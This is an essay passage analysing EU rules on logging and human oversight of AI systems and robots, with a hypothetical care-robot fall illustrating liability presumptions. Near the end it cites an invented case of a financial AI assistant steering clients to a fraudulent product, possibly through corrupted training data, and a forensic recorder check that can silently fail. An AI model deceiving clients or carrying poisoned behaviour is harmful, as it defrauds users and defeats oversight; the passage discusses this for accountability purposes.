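Liability may discourage companies from raising flags. In a negligence case, 38 ignored flags help the plaintiff argue that the company knew or should have known of the danger, while a company with no flags could say it had no warning. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told the Miami Herald that no common-law rulings yet set expectations for how chatbot developers should respond to troubling conversations. Courts could reduce this incentive by asking what a careful company would have detected, not only what this one did detect. Legislators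 could go further and require companies to keep logs, as some European laws do, but a company could comply without reading them.

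## European laws that require records and penalise their absence

Three European Union laws make it risky for a manufacturer to have no record of what its machine did, or to refuse to disclose it. The AI Act requires automatic logs for some AI systems, and the Machinery Regulation requires data on certain safety decisions by software. The Product Liability Directive requires courts to presume that a product was defective if its manufacturer withholds relevant evidence. In early December 2026 none of these rules applied yet, so no court had tested them.

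| Law | Main effect on records | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Courts order disclosure and sometimes presume a defect | 9 December 2026, for products first sold from that day |
| Machinery Regulation | Manufacturers build in records of safety decisions and software versions | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, for uses listed in Annex III | Automatic logs, with human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
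| AI Act, for products under laws listed in Annex I | The same | 2 August 2028 |

### Logs and human oversight in the AI Act

The AI Act applies these duties to "high-risk" systems. Annex III covers uses such as employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. Annex I covers AI that is itself a product such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside assessment before sale. A voice agent that takes restaurant orders is in neither group, so these duties would not require anyone to keep its session logs.

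The logging rule, *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must help people find risks and substantial changes in the system. It must also support monitoring by the provider, which developed the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Its purposes do not include helping injured people prove a claim.

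artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19* makes providers keep the logs they control, and the European Commission's *Article 26* summarises a similar duty for deployers. The minimum is six months in both cases. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the wording for deployers, which also covers only logs under their control. If a robot sends its log straight to the manufacturer's servers, the care home using it may have nothing to keep.

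A company must both keep logs and make its high-risk system possible to supervise. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people can oversee such a system effectively while it is in use, so reviewing logs afterwards is not enough. Article 14 is in the same section of the Act as the logging rule and applies to the same systems. It directs oversight particularly at risks that persist despite the section's other requirements, which include logging.

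Supervisors must be able to notice anomalies, override the system and halt it with a stop button or something similar, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Article 14 requires prior approval only when a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. People usually have time for that check. A stop button is less useful against a robot arm that moves in a fraction of a second, though it might prevent a second movement like the one that dragged the woman in San Francisco.

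The EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The duties had been due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026 and to Annex I products a year later. The EU said it did so because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities.

For some products the delay will be much longer. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a model before the duties apply, it can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A company could launch a medical robot in July 2028 and sell it for years without the required log.

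### What the Machinery Regulation adds

Many care robots will count as machinery, which the July 2026 amendment removed from the AI Act's direct logging and oversight duties. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, the amendment should spare manufacturers a separate assessment under each law.

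The European Union's Machinery Regulation contains two recording duties, which apply from 20 January 2027. Control systems must log interventions and new versions of safety software, and keep the log available for five years after each upload. A machine with "self-evolving" behaviour and some autonomy must also record data on the decisions of its software-based safety systems and keep the data for one year. A manufacturer could argue that a neural network that stopped learning before sale is not self-evolving, which would exempt many robots from the second duty.

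Both records exist "exclusively" to show a national authority, on its reasoned request, that the machine conforms. The regulation gives an injured person no right to see them. A manufacturer might argue that the word "exclusively" prevents a court from using them in a compensation claim. That reading seems poor, because the Product Liability Directive makes no exception for such data, but the courts will have to settle it.

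The authority can compel a manufacturer to act, whereas the NTSB could only make recommendations after the Tempe crash. If a machine does not comply, the authority must require the manufacturer to correct it, and the manufacturer must correct every affected product it has sold in the EU. If the manufacturer fails to act, the authority must restrict sales or have the machine withdrawn or recalled.

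The Machinery Regulation, too, requires human control as well as records. The list that requires a year of decision data also requires that people can correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Emergency stops must back up other safeguards rather than replace them. Designers must also avoid monitoring work that requires lengthy concentration, such as the job Uber gave its operator.

The articles that the Commission must carry over from the AI Act do not include Article 26, which requires deployers to assign competent people to oversee the system and to keep its logs. A care home might therefore have neither duty under these laws if its robot counts as machinery, though it would have both if the robot counts as a high-risk medical device.

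### When a court must presume a defect

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), lets people claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving that it was careless. It applies to software, and it covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. A correction from May 2026 closed a one-day gap in the original wording, which would have left products first sold on 9 December 2026 under neither this directive nor the 1985 one it replaces.

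The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understood form. Such a requirement would have helped the investigators of the staged exoskeleton accident, who struggled to read the exoskeleton's log.

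The court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to protect against the damage that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, apply the second presumption to products that lack a legally required means of logging (European Union, 2024). This connects the directive to the other two laws. Postponing the AI Act therefore also postponed some of the directive's effect, because a claimant cannot use a breach of the Act's logging duty to obtain the presumption until that duty applies to the product.

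### A care robot with no log

Suppose a company launches a care robot in September 2028, after all three laws apply. The following March, a care home resident holds the robot's arm to get out of a chair, falls and breaks her hip. She says the arm dropped, but the company says she let go. The robot counts as machinery, and its safety software uses machine learning to judge whether somebody is leaning on the arm and continues to learn after sale.

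A full log could settle the dispute by showing the order of events. If the arm moved down before the load on it disappeared, the resident has strong evidence of a defect. If the load disappeared first, she will probably lose unless she can show that the log is wrong. If there is no log, her position depends on why.

| What happened to the log | What the resident must show | Position of the manufacturer |
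|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer disclosed it in full | Defect, injury and causal link, using the log if it helps | No automatic presumption of a defect |
| Robot lacked the required recorder | That it lacked one, plus injury and causal link | Must rebut a presumed defect |
| Manufacturer has it but refuses to disclose it | A plausible claim, then injury and causal link | Must rebut a presumed defect |
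| Manufacturer lawfully deleted it before the claim | Injury, excessive difficulty of proof, and that a defect probably caused the fall | Must rebut a presumed defect and causal link if she succeeds |
| Only the care home had it, and lost it | The same | The same, though she may also be able to sue the home under national law |

In the last two rows, the manufacturer has no log at its disposal, so failing to disclose one does not automatically create a presumption. She would need other evidence that a defect was likely, such as similar falls in other homes or testimony from a carer who heard the motor, but she would not have to explain how the software worked.

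Even if the court presumes a defect, the resident must also establish a link between that defect and her fall. The court presumes this link if the injury is typical of the defect, but a broken hip is not a typical result of a missing recorder. The directive does not specify what kind of defect a court should presume when a recorder is missing. If the court presumed that the robot was unsafe in the way she described, the causal link would be easy to establish. That reading fits the directive's aim of easing proof, but a court could take a narrower one. She would then have to show that proof was excessively difficult and that a defect had probably caused her fall.

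The manufacturer could try to rebut the presumption by testing the arm or by producing logs from the same model in other homes. If it failed, it might have to pay even though the resident had simply let go. This is a reasonable risk to put on the manufacturer, which can avoid it by fitting a recorder and disclosing the data.

The presumption is less effective against a company that is hiding a damaging log. Disclosing a log that shows the arm dropped would give the claimant proof of the defect, whereas if the company refuses, the court only presumes the defect and the company can still try to rebut that presumption. The directive leaves sanctions for refusing to disclose to national law, so in some countries hiding the log may be worth the risk. The presumption works better against companies that would benefit from having no evidence, because it makes it harder for them to escape liability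 for lack of proof, one of Shavell's main concerns. A court also has to know that a log exists, and Tesla said for years that it did not have the Key Largo file.

The manufacturer would have to show the authority responsible for machinery that the robot could record its safety decisions. Under the requirements due by August 2028, it would also have to show that people could supervise and interrupt the robot. A full log would not make up for staff having no way to stop it. The authority could order changes to the other robots, but it would not compensate the resident.

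### Records that expire before the claim

The required retention periods are short compared with the time people have to sue.

| Record or right | Period |
|---|---|
| AI Act logs | At least six months |
| Machinery data on safety decisions | One year after collection |
| Machinery log of interventions and software versions | Five years after each upload |
| Time to sue under the directive | Three years after the person knows, or should know, of the damage, the defect and who is liable |
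| Final limit for suing | Ten years after the product was first sold, or 25 if an injury was slow to appear |

If the resident sued two years after her fall, the manufacturer could have lawfully deleted the data on the arm's decisions. It would still have a record of the software version, but that would help investigators only if they could run the same version again. Manufacturers should have to lock the full log as soon as somebody reports an injury. The resident's lawyer should also ask for the log in writing straight away.

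### Cost and privacy

Companies object that keeping records is expensive, and the EU accepted part of this argument when it postponed the AI Act's duties. Finding the right data is usually a bigger problem than storing them. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that most medium-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that these cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. A company could test this cheaply by asking staff to produce the log of one ordinary afternoon. Under the directive, a court could request the same kind of log, so the company has good reason to run the test first.

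Privacy is a stronger objection in a care home, where a robot's cameras may film residents washing or dressing. EU data protection law still applies, including data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should keep no more personal data than it needs. None of the three laws specifically requires a care robot to keep video. Investigators could answer many questions about the fall from records of joint positions, forces and software versions, without images of anyone's body.

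Investigators might still need images to find out why a neural network misjudged the resident's posture. The robot could store a few minutes of images and overwrite them unless it detects a fall or someone presses a button.

### Logs that protect the company

A manufacturer decides what its robot records, so it may choose data that tend to make the user look at fault. For example, the log might contain the software's conclusion that "user released arm" but not the force readings behind it. The user could then be unable to challenge that conclusion even if the manufacturer disclosed every entry.

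Under the directive, the presumption for excessively difficult cases applies even after a company has disclosed its evidence, so a company with a useless log can still be held liable. The Machinery Regulation requires a machine to collect evidence of changes to its software, whether legitimate or not, which should make it harder to alter the robot unnoticed after an accident. Neither rule ensures that the company chooses impartially which data to record.

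An independent recorder would be better. *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* (2026) specifies one for industrial robots, with eleven requirements that an outside body could check. The recorder responds too slowly to prevent an accident, so it only provides evidence. The paper also warns that if the recorder sets its baseline while a robot is starting up, one of its checks can silently stop working and the record will still look normal. The paper reports no tests on real robots, so the recorder's benefits are unproven, but the warning applies to manufacturers' own logs too.

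Access to the log may not be enough to find the cause. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can examine the logs and instructions, but only the model's developer can check whether someone had corrupted the training data. An outside regulator starts with little more than the assistant's inputs and outputs. In the care home, the log might show that the software misjudged the resident's grip but not why, if the cause lay in training data that only the manufacturer held. A court could order the manufacturer to disclose those data if the resident's lawyers knew to ask for them.

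### What counts as enough

The AI Act lists minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. Providers of other systems must work out which events are relevant to the Act's purposes. The Machinery Regulation does not define "data on the safety related decision-making process" any more precisely. A manufacturer could therefore comply in good faith and still learn in court that it had recorded the wrong things.

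*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a log of inputs, outputs, software versions and errors is not enough when people and AI work together. Many serious failures happen because people were confused about who was responsible or because nobody carried out the oversight. In the care home, such a log might show that the robot sent an alarm but not whether anyone was assigned to answer it. Recording everything the staff did would be intrusive, but recording the alarm, the person on duty and the time of any response would usually be enough.

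No single list would suit every machine, but that is a reason to write separate standards rather than drop the duty. Those drafting a standard for care robots could start from common accidents and identify the data that would distinguish their likely causes. For a fall, they would need the load on the arm, the positions ordered by the software, and the positions the arm reached, all recorded often enough to show which changed first.
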